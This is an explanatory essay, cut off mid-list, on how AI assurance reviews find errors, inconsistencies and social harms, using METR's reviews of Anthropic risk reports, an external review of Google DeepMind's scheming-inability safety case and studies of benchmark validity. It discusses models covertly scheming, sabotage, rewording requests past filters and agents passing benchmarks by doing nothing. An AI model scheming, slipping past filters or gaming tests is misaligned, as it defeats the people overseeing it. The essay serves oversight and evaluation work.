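# How AI assurance reviews detect errors, inconsistencies and harm to society

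## What is an AI assurance review, and what does it look for?

An AI assurance review is a structured examination of an AI system and of the organisation that builds or runs it. It produces a reasoned judgement and a list of findings, which are faults or gaps reported with their evidence and severity. A finding can look very small. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed part of a risk report, in which a developer publishes the risks of its models and explains why it judges them acceptable. The report came from Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, and METR noticed that Anthropic had counted one missing answer in a staff survey as a "no". The survey had only sixteen respondents, and Anthropic's conclusion rested mainly on it.

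Reviewers examine claims, which are statements about a system or an organisation that can be checked against evidence, such as "This model cannot replace a junior researcher" or "We test every model before we release it". The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) divides the work into measuring how a system functions, evaluating its risks and effects, and communicating the results to the people who need them. In AI research, "evaluation" usually has a narrower sense, a test of what a model can do or tends to do. Such a test provides evidence for a review but cannot replace one. Accountants use the term "agreed-upon procedures engagement" for carrying out a fixed set of procedures and reporting the facts without an opinion. ICAEW, the professional body for chartered accountants in England and Wales, does not count this as assurance. A published table of benchmark scores is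 arguably not assurance either, since somebody still has to judge which claims the scores support.

The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), also a British government document, lists firms that develop AI, firms that deploy it and outside providers as possible reviewers. In an internal review, a developer's own staff check the system. In a customer-led review, a customer such as a hospital or bank checks a system that it has bought or is about to buy. A third party is outside the organisation that builds or runs the system. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines a third party more broadly, as anyone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. Read literally, that definition would include a colleague from another department.

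### Audit and assurance

The word "assurance" comes from accountancy, as does much of the structure of an assurance review. *The roadmap to an effective AI assurance ecosystem* (2021), published by the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation (CDEI), a British government body, requires five elements taken from accounting: three parties (the one responsible for the thing under review, the practitioner who examines it, and the user who relies on the result), an agreed subject matter, suitable criteria to measure it against, sufficient and appropriate evidence, and a conclusion. For AI, the criteria cause much of the difficulty. Kim and colleagues interviewed eleven people involved with two AI systems and six specialists in assurance and governance. The interviewees said that standards were mostly internal and ad hoc, and that in some organisations individual team leads set them.

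The accountant's conclusion can give reasonable or limited assurance, but never absolute assurance. To give reasonable assurance, the accountant must do enough work to reduce the risk of a wrong opinion to an acceptably low level, and then states that, in their opinion, the report is right. For limited assurance, the accountant does a narrower search and states that they found nothing to suggest the report is wrong. Readers can judge how much weight to give that statement only if they know how thorough the search was, so ICAEW expects a limited assurance report to outline the work done.

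Kim and colleagues also draw on accountancy to distinguish checking a statement from examining the process that produced it. In their account, an audit verifies a firm's statements and records against the activities they represent, while an assurance looks at how the firm produces those records, through employee feedback, observation and quality controls. Their source is an accounting firm's blog, and ICAEW instead treats the yearly audit of a company's accounts as one kind of assurance engagement. Auditors also examine processes when they test a company's internal controls, the procedures meant to prevent or catch faults. They ask whether the control as described could do its job, whether the company has put it in place, and whether the outcomes match those of a working control. If the controls work, the auditor can do less direct checking of the figures. The distinction is sound, but one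 auditor may do both kinds of work. An AI reviewer can likewise choose between rerunning a test and examining the procedure that produced the result.

Kim and colleagues apply the distinction to AI and draw three contrasts. Assurance covers the process behind a system as well as its outcomes, which are the focus of an audit. It also continues throughout the system's life, whereas auditors mostly arrive after deployment. Finally, audits are more punitive, in that the auditor establishes what is wrong and which rules the system breaks, while assurance is often more constructive, with the reviewer helping the organisation reduce risks. On this view, an audit is a major element of assurance.

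The third contrast is the weakest. METR's review of Anthropic was critical, but it also contained advice on how to run better surveys, and METR wrote an updated version, *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), to take account of corrections it expected Anthropic to make. Kim and colleagues say they chose the word "assurance" partly for its connotations. Others use "audit" for the whole activity. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines an audit as a rigorous third-party check of developers' safety and security claims, and of their systems and practices, with deep access to non-public information. ("Frontier" AI is general-purpose AI no more than a year behind the best.) Such audits would include nearly everything Kim and colleagues reserve for assurance: auditors would look at governance as well as models, return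 throughout development and deployment, make recommendations, and grade how much confidence an audit deserves on a four-step scale of AI Assurance Levels.

The simplest usage is to reserve "audit" for a check against set criteria and treat it as part of assurance. But a reader who sees "audit" on a published report should check the report's scope before relying on its title. ICAEW warns that confusion over these terms can produce false assurance, meaning confidence that the work does not justify.

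### Kinds of fault

An error is a false statement or a step of reasoning that fails. Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model could help someone make a weapon, and tests a version trained to refuse such questions. The low score then reflects the refusals, so the developer learns little about what the model knows. For this reason, Brundage and colleagues want auditors to have access to versions with few safeguards.

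An inconsistency arises when two things that ought to agree do not. A reviewer can report one without knowing which side is right, so inconsistencies are a good place to start. Some are between documents. Anthropic wrote in its risk report that no survey participant believed its model Claude Opus 4.6 met the relevant threshold, the level of capability at which a developer has said it will act. But in the system card, the technical description that accompanies a model, Anthropic had disclosed that five participants at first answered otherwise, then lowered their estimates or explained their answers when staff followed up. An inconsistency can also be between what a company promised and what it did, as when it commits to finishing a safety test before release but its own dated records show that the release came first. In a third kind, a summary does not match its data, as with the miscounted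 survey answer.

Missing evidence is harder to notice, because nothing on the page is wrong. One system Kim and colleagues studied was a public agency's tool for allocating housing assistance. A staff member who was going to use it wanted concrete information on the model's downstream effects but had no way to get it, and so could not tell whether the tool was excellent or poor.

A vulnerability is a weakness that lets someone use the system to cause harm or gain access to what it should protect. Examples include rewording a forbidden request to get it past a chatbot's filter, and a security gap that would let a thief copy the model.

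AI systems can cause social harm without an attacker or a malfunction. Brundage and colleagues put risks that emerge from the interaction between people and AI systems in a separate category, which includes addiction, emotional dependence and the facilitation of self-harm. A companion chatbot's replies could each pass a test while some users come to depend on it in ways that damage their lives. Harm can also affect one group more than others, as when a scoring system gives systematically worse results for some applicants.

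These kinds overlap. The miscounted answer was both an error and an inconsistency, and it also involved missing evidence, which was what that respondent would have said. We still separate them because reviewers find them by different means. Someone may find an inconsistency in an afternoon by reading the documents, but they can't learn how a chatbot affects its users over a year just by reading.

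### Material faults and unsupported conclusions

Accountants call a fault material when it could change a decision someone makes based on the report. ICAEW gives the example of a 0.05% inaccuracy in a final figure, which probably makes no difference unless that 0.05% is the difference between two tax brackets. Materiality therefore depends on more than size, and ICAEW treats it as a matter of professional judgement.

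METR rates issues on a three-step scale by how much they affect the key conclusion of the document under review. A minor issue is very unlikely to change that conclusion. A significant issue introduces meaningful uncertainty about a claim but leaves the key conclusion standing, and a critical issue is severe enough that it probably affects the key conclusion. METR rated the miscounted answer significant. It rated no issue critical, but said that without evidence from other sources it would probably have asked Anthropic for much more information, and would have rated some issues critical if the answers had not been good enough. How serious a fault is can therefore depend on what else the reviewer knows.

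A conclusion can fail a review because it is false or because nobody has shown it to be true. Financial auditing rules separate these two problems. The Irish audit regulator's *International Standard on Auditing (Ireland) 705* (IAASA, 2026) requires an auditor to modify the usual opinion if the evidence shows that the accounts contain a material misstatement, or if the auditor cannot get enough evidence to conclude that they are free of one. If either problem is material but limited in extent, the auditor gives a "qualified" opinion, which approves the accounts except for the matter named. If misstatements are pervasive, for example because they run through much of the accounts, the auditor gives an "adverse" opinion, which means that the accounts do not give a fair picture. If evidence is lacking and the possible effects could be pervasive, the auditor "disclaims" and gives no opinion. The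 company has to correct the accounts after an adverse opinion, whereas a disclaimer requires it to produce the missing evidence.

METR reached a "not shown" verdict on Anthropic's report. Anthropic had concluded that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or a less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development in any field. METR agreed with this conclusion but said the report did not establish it. Its agreement drew on its own tests of the model and on the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

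METR also wrote that, on the evidence in the report alone, it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion. An accountant in that position would decline to give an opinion. The difference arguably arises because calling a risk "very low" already expresses confidence, so thin evidence counts against the claim rather than just leaving it open.

### When a review can happen

Kim and colleagues divide the life of an AI system into seven stages, and the evidence available to a reviewer changes from stage to stage.

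| Stage | What happens | What a reviewer can see |
|---|---|---|
| Value proposition | The organisation decides what problem to solve and whether AI would improve on current practice | The business case, and whether anyone asked the future users |
| Problem formulation | Staff turn the need into technical choices | What the model will predict, including any proxy (a stand-in for what one wants to know, such as health spending for health need) |
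| Data collection and processing | Developers select, label, link and clean the data | Sources, labelling rules, people absent from the data |
| Statistical modelling | Developers choose a model and fit it | The alternatives, and the measure of success |
| Testing and validation | Developers decide whether the model is good enough to deploy | Test results and conditions, while repair is still fairly cheap |
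| Deployment | The model becomes part of a larger decision system | How staff act on its output, and which safeguards are running |
| Monitoring | Staff record the model's behaviour and respond to it | Logs, incidents, falling performance, effects on people |

Kim and colleagues argue for reviewing AI systems early. The other system in their study was a tool for tagging business documents at a large private firm. According to one interviewee, the project began because the business wanted to show that it was doing something with AI. Nobody had adequately consulted the staff whose work the tool was meant to support, it was poorly received in testing, and the firm never deployed it. The researchers argue that with a review at the first stage, the project would have failed at lower cost. Early reviewers can also find people who still remember why they made their choices, whereas the housing tool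 had passed through three successive teams. The evidence for early review is suggestive at best. Both reviews were retrospective, and the researchers relied on interviews without collecting data, performance figures or documentation, so they could not measure what an earlier review would have saved.

Reviewers cannot detect everything early on. CDEI separates impact assessment, which anticipates a system's effects, from impact evaluation, which looks back at them after the system is in use. Testing just before release falls between the two and has caught faults in time. Brundage and colleagues report that government institutes in Britain and the United States found safety issues at this stage, which developers then fixed. Developers of the most capable models may also use them internally, and tests of public products cannot cover that use. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*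 (2026) is a pilot review of the risks from AI agents inside such companies. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for the review, including the models' raw written reasoning.

Findings can also go out of date, because a developer may change the model, the surrounding software or the safeguards. Brundage and colleagues warn that an accurate conclusion can become misleading within days or weeks. They want auditors to state the conditions under which each conclusion holds, and to review the system again after events such as a major training run, a release or a serious incident. Later evidence can also support a developer's case. METR was persuaded about Claude Opus 4.6 partly because the public had used it for months without any credible report of the feared automation, which Anthropic could not have cited in February.

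## How does a reviewer turn claims into findings?

Suppose a developer promises that its chatbot will refuse at least 99% of the dangerous requests in a test, then reports that it refused 990 of 1,000, or exactly 99%. A reviewer first sets the scope and criteria, lists the claims and breaks each into parts that someone can check. The reviewer then gathers evidence, compares the sources, grades any faults, hears the developer's reply and writes the report. In practice, the order is looser because a document that arrives late can change what a claim means.

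### Scope, criteria and claims

Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) carried out most of these steps as outsiders in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Google DeepMind had published one arguing that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm by scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. Six reviewers each spent about a day a week on the case for three months, roughly four person-months in total. Google DeepMind clarified its main claim before they started and could comment on a draft near the end, but the reviewers had little other contact with the company.

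The reviewers had trouble establishing what the claim covered. They could not tell whether Google DeepMind had relied on the safety case when it decided to deploy the model, or had written it only as exploratory research. The case was about "internal deployment", which could mean a few research teams or the whole of Google, with some 185,000 employees and products such as Search and Android. "The model" might or might not include the tools, memory and safeguards around it. The paper also did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers defined it themselves as a single incident with losses above $1 billion, 100 to 1,000 deaths, or thousands of casualties. They needed a definition to proceed, but a developer can object that it never agreed to the reviewers' criterion.

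The hypothetical developer stated a criterion of 99%, but the reviewer still has to ask whether that means the score on this test or the share of all dangerous requests that the model would refuse. In this example, the promise concerns the test score, and the developer's written protocol defines a refusal as a reply in which the model declines to help. The result will depend on both details.

Listing the claims also takes judgement, because developers rarely label the important ones. For its review of Anthropic's report on automated research, METR chose five claims as central to the argument, paraphrasing or merging some of them. Reviewers then break each claim into the premises it depends on. Google DeepMind's argument had two. The first was that an AI with unintended aims would need both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness (roughly, knowledge of what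 it is and of its circumstances) to cause severe harm. The second was that Gemini 2.5 Pro lacked at least one of these. Together they imply that Gemini 2.5 Pro could not cause severe harm even if it had unintended aims, so a critic only has to undermine one premise. Two of the reviewers took one premise each, wrote down every reason for doubt they could find (safety engineers call these "defeaters"), and then criticised each other's work.

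The refusal claim also combines several smaller claims: that the developer sent 1,000 requests, that all of them were dangerous, that the model replied to each, that the scoring software sorted the replies correctly, and that somebody added them up correctly. If any of these is false, the published percentage may be wrong but still look plausible.

### Confirming a result or testing it another way

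A reviewer can check how the developer tested a safety claim, or test the claim by other methods. The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry body of AI developers, calls the first a confirmatory assessment and the second a robustness assessment. Outside experts may also design tests for a developer that lacks the expertise, but this adds to the developer's work rather than checking it.

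| Method | What the assessor does | What the assessor can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Replication (confirmatory) | Reruns key tests with the same prompts and scoring | Flaws in the design of the test |
| Methodology review (confirmatory) | Asks whether the test measures what the developer thinks it measures | Coding errors and failures that occur only when the test runs |
| Holistic review (confirmatory) | Follows the reasoning from results to safety conclusion | Differences between the documented system and the one in use |
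| Open-ended assessment (robustness) | Applies tests of the assessor's own choosing | Errors in the developer's original figures |
| Adversarial testing (robustness) | Tries to defeat the safeguards as an attacker would | Attacks that nobody on the team thinks of |

Full replication is expensive and may require a nearly identical version of the model. According to the Frontier Model Forum, assessors therefore mostly rerun results that are surprising, safety-critical or close to a threshold. The Forum suggests that targeted confirmation may be enough for a model far below the thresholds, while a model near or above them might also need robustness testing. The Forum's members are the companies under assessment, so this is better read as an account of what they do or would accept than as an independent standard.

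The reported 99% only just meets the promised 99%. The reviewer asks for the protocol, the scoring script and the raw log, and arranges to interview the engineer who ran the test. The reviewer then sorts the log by type of reply without using the developer's script. The reviewer expects two types, refusals and answers, but finds three: 890 refusals, 10 harmful answers, and 100 blank entries with a timeout error code, meaning that the test software stopped waiting before the model had replied. The script had counted the blank entries as refusals because it scored every reply without harmful content that way. The engineer confirms this in the interview.

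Under the protocol, a timeout is not a refusal. Removing the 100 timeouts from both counts leaves 990 − 100 = 890 refusals among 1,000 − 100 = 900 completed requests, so the true refusal rate is 890 ÷ 900, or 98.9%. The promised 99% would have required 891 refusals, one more than the model made.

The 100 missing replies matter more than that narrow margin suggests. If the model would have refused all of them, its score on the full test would be 990 of 1,000, or 99%. If it would have answered all of them, the score would be 890, or 89%. The developer had published the best case, which may be unlikely because a detailed answer usually takes longer to write than a refusal and so is more likely to time out. The reviewer can check by having the developer rerun those requests with a longer time limit.

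If the promise had been about dangerous requests in general, the reviewer could not say whether the developer had kept it, because the usual 95% confidence interval for the refusal rate runs from roughly 98% to 99.4% when the 900 requests are treated as a random sample. The reviewer would have had the same doubt with the original 1,000 requests, even if every entry had been correct.

The choice of method mattered here, because someone who reviewed only the written test design would have missed the timeouts. A robustness team that reworded the requests would probably have missed them too, although it might have found something worse, such as a phrasing that the model nearly always answers.

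Reviewers can also test a claim about the world by looking for counterexamples. Google DeepMind supported its first premise partly by claiming that people under ordinary workplace oversight cannot cause severe harm. Barrett and colleagues responded with two accidents, neither of which required stealth. In July 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers, at an estimated cost of $2 billion or more in Britain alone. In 2012, faulty code at the trading firm Knight Capital sent more than four million orders to market in 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. The second example is weaker than the reviewers suggest, because the loss was well below their own $1 billion threshold for severe harm. The CrowdStrike accident exceeded that threshold, and one good counterexample is enough to refute "cannot". However, because both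 were accidents, they do not show how easily someone could cause the same harm on purpose.

### Grading the faults

In its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026), METR assesses each claim on three dimensions. The first is adequacy of information, which is whether the developer has explained its evidence clearly or has left ambiguities that it could easily resolve by sharing more. The second is analytical rigour, which is whether the reasoning supports the claim and whether the developer is as confident as the evidence warrants. The third is agreement, which is whether METR believes the claim based on evidence from the developer or anyone else. The first two dimensions come from an earlier METR review of the same company (METR, 2025).

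On the first two dimensions, a claim's worst issue determines its rating. A claim with no issues, or only minor ones, is rated "sufficient". One significant issue makes the rating "significant issue(s)", and one critical issue makes it "critical issue(s)". For agreement, METR has used the ratings "agree", "mostly agree" and "uncertain".

A reviewer who marks agreement separately can accept a conclusion and still reject the argument for it, as METR did with Anthropic's claim about automated research. The marks are not fully independent, though, because METR reserves "critical", the lowest mark for an argument, for an issue severe enough to make it significantly disagree with the report's key conclusion. Read literally, this rule prevents reviewers who accept the conclusion for other reasons from marking the argument critical, however poor it is.

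METR put Anthropic's miscounted survey answer under adequacy of information, and the timeouts belong there too, because the developer left out something that readers needed. Their severity depends on the developer's key conclusion. If it is "We kept our 99% promise", the issue is critical, since the corrected count reverses that conclusion. If it is that the model poses little risk of misuse, the same issue might be significant or even minor, because the model gave ten harmful answers on either count. A reviewer who thought ten acceptable before will probably still think so, at least until the reruns are finished.

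Barrett and colleagues considered rating numerically how strongly each piece of evidence supported a claim, by comparing how likely the evidence would be if the claim were true with how likely it would be if the claim were false. But they reported only verbal grades, from strong confirmation to disconfirmation, because the probabilities would have been highly subjective and the pieces of evidence overlapped. The two team members who did this work found that it forced them to look at the evidence from several angles, but they did not find the outputs directly useful.

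### The reply and the wording

A reviewer who publishes without hearing from the developer risks reporting faults that the developer could have explained with one more document. METR began its review of the automated research section on 6 March 2026, sent Anthropic an itemised list of disagreements on 25 March and a draft on 14 April, and delivered the finished review on 27 April. In the sabotage review, METR labelled some objections as resolved by private correspondence, so readers can see that it raised them and why it dropped them.

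One issue in that review resembles the timeouts. Anthropic had run an automated scan of its training environments for anything that would reward a model for seeking power, and METR learned in correspondence that the scan had failed on 4% of them. Anthropic said that people had looked over the unscanned environments and found them no more worrying than the rest. Partly because of this, METR lowered its concern about the scan from significant to minor. A reply can also raise new doubts. Anthropic told METR that an experiment on covert side tasks had methodological problems and that the model's real score was probably lower than reported. METR became slightly less worried about that score but slightly more inclined to expect unnoticed problems in other experiments.

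A reviewer can hear a company's reply without asking for its approval. For its pilot review of several companies, METR sent them a draft a week before the planned publication date, explicitly as a notice, and made minor edits after they commented.

The invented developer might reply that it has now rerun the 100 requests and the model refused them all. The reviewer would ask for the new log. If the log confirmed this, the score would be 990 of 1,000 after all. The reviewer would then lower the grade but still record that the developer had no basis for the figure when it published it. If the model answered just one of the 100, the score would be 989 of 1,000, which is 98.9% again.

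For the wording, a reviewer can borrow from public auditing. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) sets standards for government audits, and under GAO's *Additional GAGAS Requirements for Conducting Financial Audits* an auditor develops up to four elements of a finding, as far as each is relevant. The criteria are what ought to be the case, the condition is what the auditor found, the cause explains the difference, and the effect is its consequence. The refusal finding might read:

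> The company promised a refusal rate of at least 99% on this test and reported 99% (990 of 1,000). We counted 890 refusals, 10 harmful answers and 100 requests that timed out. The company's scoring script counted timeouts as refusals. Of the 900 requests that received a reply, the model refused 98.9%, one refusal short of the promise. The company should correct the published figure, rerun the 100 requests that timed out and check every other test it scored with this script.

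The last recommendation depends on knowing the cause. If the reviewer had reported only the wrong total, the company could have corrected one number and left the script in use. The finding also doesn't allege dishonesty, because the reviewer has no evidence of it. METR sometimes also drafts a replacement sentence, beginning "It would be more accurate to describe the result as".

### Reviewing a whole system

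The refusal claim came with a log, but a reviewer can't learn from a log whether anyone asked the future users if they wanted the system. For questions like this, the reviewer has to talk to people. Kim and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University designed a framework for reviewing an entire AI system largely through interviews.

The reviewer begins by naming the people who fill six roles. Leaders set the goals, designers turn a need into a technical problem, developers prepare the data and train the model, and deployers pilot the system and fit it into existing work. End-users act on the system's output. Impacted communities, the sixth role, include everyone the system affects and the advocates who represent them. One person may fill several roles. The reviewer then uses a responsibility assignment matrix, a grid with the roles down the side and the stages of the system's life along the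 top. Each cell records how involved a role was at that stage. Kim and colleagues leave the cells empty because responsibilities vary between systems. Once filled in, the grid helps the reviewer decide whom to question most closely, and about what.

Most interviewees get the same general questions about each stage, such as who should own the key decisions and what they would change. Other questions depend on the role:

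- Leaders explain which alternatives to AI they considered and what would make them shut the system down.
- Designers describe how they turned the real problem into a problem for AI.
- Developers explain how they handled missing values and how well the model works for different groups.
- Deployers say how they would know when to withdraw the model and return to an earlier version.
- End-users describe how they use the output to reach a decision.
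- Members of impacted communities say how the model could affect them and how they can give their views. Their questions are not tied to stages, since they may know little about the model.

The reviewer also collects artefacts (data, source code, models and documentation) and uses them, along with the interviews, to assign scores in a maturity matrix. The matrix has 41 subcategories, such as data collection, monitoring and stakeholder engagement. Each gets a process score based on the interviews and an outcome score based on the artefacts, making 82 scores in all. Each score is lagging, basic, intermediate or industry-leading. Under "organisational feasibility", for example, the process is lagging if the team never considered how people do the task today, and the outcome is lagging if current practice beats the AI system in every relevant respect. A team can plan carefully and still build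 something that fits badly into people's work. Kim and colleagues do not claim that good process causes good outcomes, and they treat each as an incomplete signal of quality.

The scores determine a grade for each stage.

| Grade | Meaning | When a stage receives it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Inadequate access to perform the evaluation | The reviewer cannot score at least one subcategory |
| 2 | Adequate access, but the system falls short of baseline expectations | At least one score is lagging |
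| 3 | The system meets the baseline, without evidence of best practice | The lowest score is basic |
| 4 | The system meets best practice | Every score is intermediate or higher |

The lowest stage grade becomes the grade for the whole system, so high scores elsewhere cannot offset a weak one. One missing score can also put the whole system in grade 1, which stops an organisation from earning a good grade on a partial view. But if one stage gets a 1 and another a 2, the rules as written call for both overall grades. Assuming the lower grade applies, the headline is "inadequate access" and omits the fault the reviewer found. An organisation with something to hide might prefer that result. The report template also lists the grade for each stage, which readers would do well to check first. For any score of lagging or basic, the reviewer recommends steps for the organisation to reach the next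 level.

### What the pilots found

Two members of the research team tried the framework on the two systems described earlier. In interviews of one to two hours each, they spoke to four people about the document-tagging tool, which the firm had already decommissioned, and seven about the housing tool, which was still in testing. The interviews revealed faults that a reviewer would not have found by rerunning a test. In the tagging project, there was pressure to use AI, users were not consulted, and work went ahead with little evidence that the tool was technically feasible. One designer described the result as "building something that no one was asking for". The housing project had no data on downstream effects.

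Kim and colleagues also interviewed six specialists, three from financial services, two from the car industry and one from a nonprofit. They judged the framework from a ten-minute presentation and had not used it. Most thought it sound and easy to learn. Two saw little danger of a reviewer making mistakes with it, while three expected errors, for example because assessors differ in skill and judgement. One called it too high-level, and another thought it less suited to general-purpose AI. A lawyer in the car industry could not imagine any organisation they had worked with agreeing to a third-party review.

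The pilots tested only part of the framework. The researchers used only interviews, so they had no proper basis for the outcome scores, and under their own rules neither system could have received more than a grade 1. They also wrote the first version of the maturity matrix after interviewing the tagging team, so the tagging tool influenced the framework and was not an independent test of it. They interviewed nobody from the impacted communities, and one housing worker doubted that people in need of housing would understand the questions.

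There was no comparison group either. An experienced reviewer with no framework might have found the same faults, and Kim and colleagues concede that one-off audits may surface similar issues. They argue for a standard procedure because it makes systems comparable and lets organisations know what to expect. They say it would take a randomised study that follows organisations over time to show whether it also leads to better systems.

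## How can a review show that test results do not support a conclusion?

A developer can report a test accurately and still draw a conclusion that does not follow from it. METR's review of Anthropic's argument about automated research shows how a reviewer finds this fault. In its February *Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic reasoned that Claude Opus 4.6 could not replace an entry-level researcher at the company, and so was still far from automating AI research as a whole. It treated AI research as an early proxy for research in other fields, and concluded that the risk of a catastrophe from automated research was very low.

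By then, automated tests could no longer support the claim about entry-level researchers. Anthropic had decided that a score below 0.6 on one suite of research tasks would rule out that level of ability, and Opus 4.6 scored 0.61. Opus 4.6 also passed the thresholds on most tasks in another suite. According to the model's *System Card* (2026), Anthropic therefore based its decision mainly on a survey of sixteen technical staff. Anthropic called this case "more tenuous than for any previous model". The risk report says more mildly that the threshold was "not as straightforward to rule out" as it had been for past models.

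### Sixteen answers

Anthropic asked the sixteen respondents whether Opus 4.6 could become a drop-in replacement for an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to its tools and scaffold (the software that runs a model and manages its attempts at a task). Eleven initially answered "unlikely", three answered "likely" and two said the model could already do it. Anthropic followed up with the five who had not chosen "unlikely", then reported that none of the respondents believed the model met the threshold. It said the five had been forecasting an easier or different threshold, or had become more pessimistic about the model on reflection.

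METR obtained the survey questions from Anthropic and found that the lowest available answer was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)". Someone who put the chance at 1% and someone who put it at 45% would both have chosen it. Sixteen such answers are compatible with a chance of nearly one in two, so they are weak support for calling the risk very low. METR rated this a significant issue and suggested adding an option such as "<1% chance" or letting people enter any percentage. It rated the small sample a minor issue. This ranking seems right, because asking a thousand people the same question would not have narrowed the range.

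METR thought the survey's wording could also nudge employees towards understating what the model could do. The title mentioned ASL-4, Anthropic's next tier of safety requirements, and the opening lines described employees' answers as a main input on whether the model had reached that tier. The key question was in a table introduced as covering capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months". METR rated the framing a minor problem and had no evidence that it had changed anyone's answer.

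The follow-up had a similar weakness, because staff followed up only the answers that implied higher risk. Anthropic had a reason to query the five, since several had given other answers that were hard to reconcile with their forecast. Some, for example, doubted that the model could handle week-long tasks even with human help. But if any of the eleven had misread the question in the opposite direction, nobody would have found out, so the follow-up could only reduce the number of worrying answers. METR saw summaries of the conversations, found no sign of strong pressure and rated this minor too. Anthropic could have avoided the problem by putting the same follow-up questions to some of the eleven.

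A more serious problem is that people may not be able to answer such a question well. In earlier randomised trials of how AI affects software developers' productivity, METR had found that people's survey answers on the subject were poorly calibrated, meaning that their estimates did not reliably match the truth. It was especially sceptical of people guessing how much a model they had barely used could improve with better tools, and it rated this issue significant. The survey's own results also suggest a problem, because the sixteen respondents' estimates of how much Opus 4.6 had raised their own productivity ranged from 30% to 700%. Different jobs could explain some of that spread, but probably not all of it.

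The miscounted answer came to light in correspondence. One of the five had never directly answered that the model fell short of the threshold. Anthropic told METR that this person "was clearly answering something different", which may well be true, but a missing answer still can't be counted as a "no". METR proposed stating that one participant had not directly answered and that the other fifteen, after follow-up, put the chance below 50%. It also noticed that Anthropic had dropped the word "modest" when describing the scaffold improvements, which made the result sound slightly stronger than it was. METR expected Anthropic to correct both points and removed these two objections from the updated version of its review. It kept the others, because correcting the count did not make the answers more precise.

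### From "no full automation" to "low risk"

Even a flawless survey would not have supported the conclusion on its own, because the argument needed two more steps. One was the assumption that AI would automate AI research before it could automate dangerous work in fields such as biology or cybersecurity. METR thought this was probably correct but wanted an explicit argument for it, such as a comparison of AI with human experts in each field. METR did not investigate it deeply because it lacked expertise in some of those fields.

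The other step was from "cannot fully automate research" to "low risk". METR objected that AI might write all the code, run all the experiments and analyse all the results while people still chose the direction of research. That would not be full automation, but it could still speed up AI progress enormously, and the speed is a large part of the danger. Anthropic's own recommendations to the industry support the objection, because they describe the worrying capability as being able to "fully automate, or otherwise dramatically accelerate" the work of top research teams. The survey's key question covered only full automation. Anthropic did have some evidence about acceleration. Staff had estimated in the survey how much the model raised their productivity, and the company also tracked how fast its models were improving. It estimated that progress had been relatively steady, but said it had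 low confidence in this.

The omission soon looked more relevant in practice. In August 2026, Axios's *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* reported that Anthropic's next risk report described signs of acceleration in models' ability to carry out automated research and development. That report also covered newer models, so it does not show that the February rating was wrong.

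METR still accepted the conclusion, but its marks for the separate claims show where it thought the argument failed. It agreed that Opus 4.6 could not fully automate research in key fields, but marked itself "uncertain" on whether this was enough to consider the risk low. Its reasons for accepting the conclusion included its own estimates of the length of software tasks that Claude models can complete, and examples of Opus 4.6's mistakes that Anthropic had shared privately. METR found the private material meaningful but still thought outside evidence was necessary. Part of that evidence was the lack of alarming reports from months of public use, which would be much weaker evidence for a model that only its developer could use, since outsiders might never hear what it had done.

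### Tests that measure the wrong thing

Most evidence about AI models comes from benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. When reviewers find a fault in a benchmark, they need to know whether it raises or lowers the score, and whether the developer's conclusion depends on a high or low one. A broken task that nobody could pass lowers the score, which makes a claim that the model is skilled overly cautious but undermines a claim that the model is too weak to be dangerous.

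A benchmark has construct validity if its scores are good evidence about the ability or tendency it is supposed to measure. For *Measuring what Matters*, Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025) had 29 experts review 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences between 2018 and 2024. Only 53.4% of the articles presented any evidence of construct validity. Most (78.2%) defined what they were measuring, but nearly half of those definitions were contested, as with "harmlessness". Fewer than 10% of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks. These percentages depend on the reviewers' judgement, and agreement was moderate (0.52, where 1 would be perfect) on the 46 articles that the team reviewed twice. The overall pattern is probably reliable, but a difference of a few points between two figures means little.

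A test's results can fail to support a conclusion even if its tasks look realistic. In τ-bench, an AI agent plays a customer-service worker who has to apply an airline's ticket rules. Some requests are deliberately impossible, such as changing a non-refundable ticket, and the scoring software passes the agent on these if the booking database ends up unchanged. Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* that an agent that does nothing passes all of these tasks, which make up 38% of the airline set. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o that tried to help customers passed 35% of the set.

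Zhu and colleagues say a sound benchmark needs two properties, task validity and outcome validity. A benchmark has task validity if an agent can complete a task if and only if it has the ability being tested. It has outcome validity if the scoring rule passes an attempt if and only if the attempt succeeded. They turned these properties into a checklist and applied it to ten popular agent benchmarks. Seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had limitations in how their results were reported.

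As the τ-bench result suggests, reviewers can easily check a test by running it on something that plainly lacks the ability being measured and seeing how well it scores. Zhu and colleagues also recommend looking for odd patterns in pilot runs. If an agent fails an easy task, the task may be impossible, and if it succeeds only on hard tasks, it may have found a shortcut. A human baseline helps too, because a score is hard to interpret without knowing how a competent person would do. Researchers can also apply the checklist to their own work, as *Automating ML for Science* (2026) does. The paper introduces a test of whether agents can improve published scientific models, and it names the lack of a human-researcher baseline as its main gap.

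### Faulty scoring

A benchmark can set the right tasks and still mark the answers wrongly. Zhu and colleagues found large errors in both directions:

- KernelBench tests whether AI can write fast, correct code for graphics chips. Its checks varied the numbers fed into the code but not the shape or memory layout of the data, so faulty programs passed, and the share of correct programs appeared about 31 percentage points too high.
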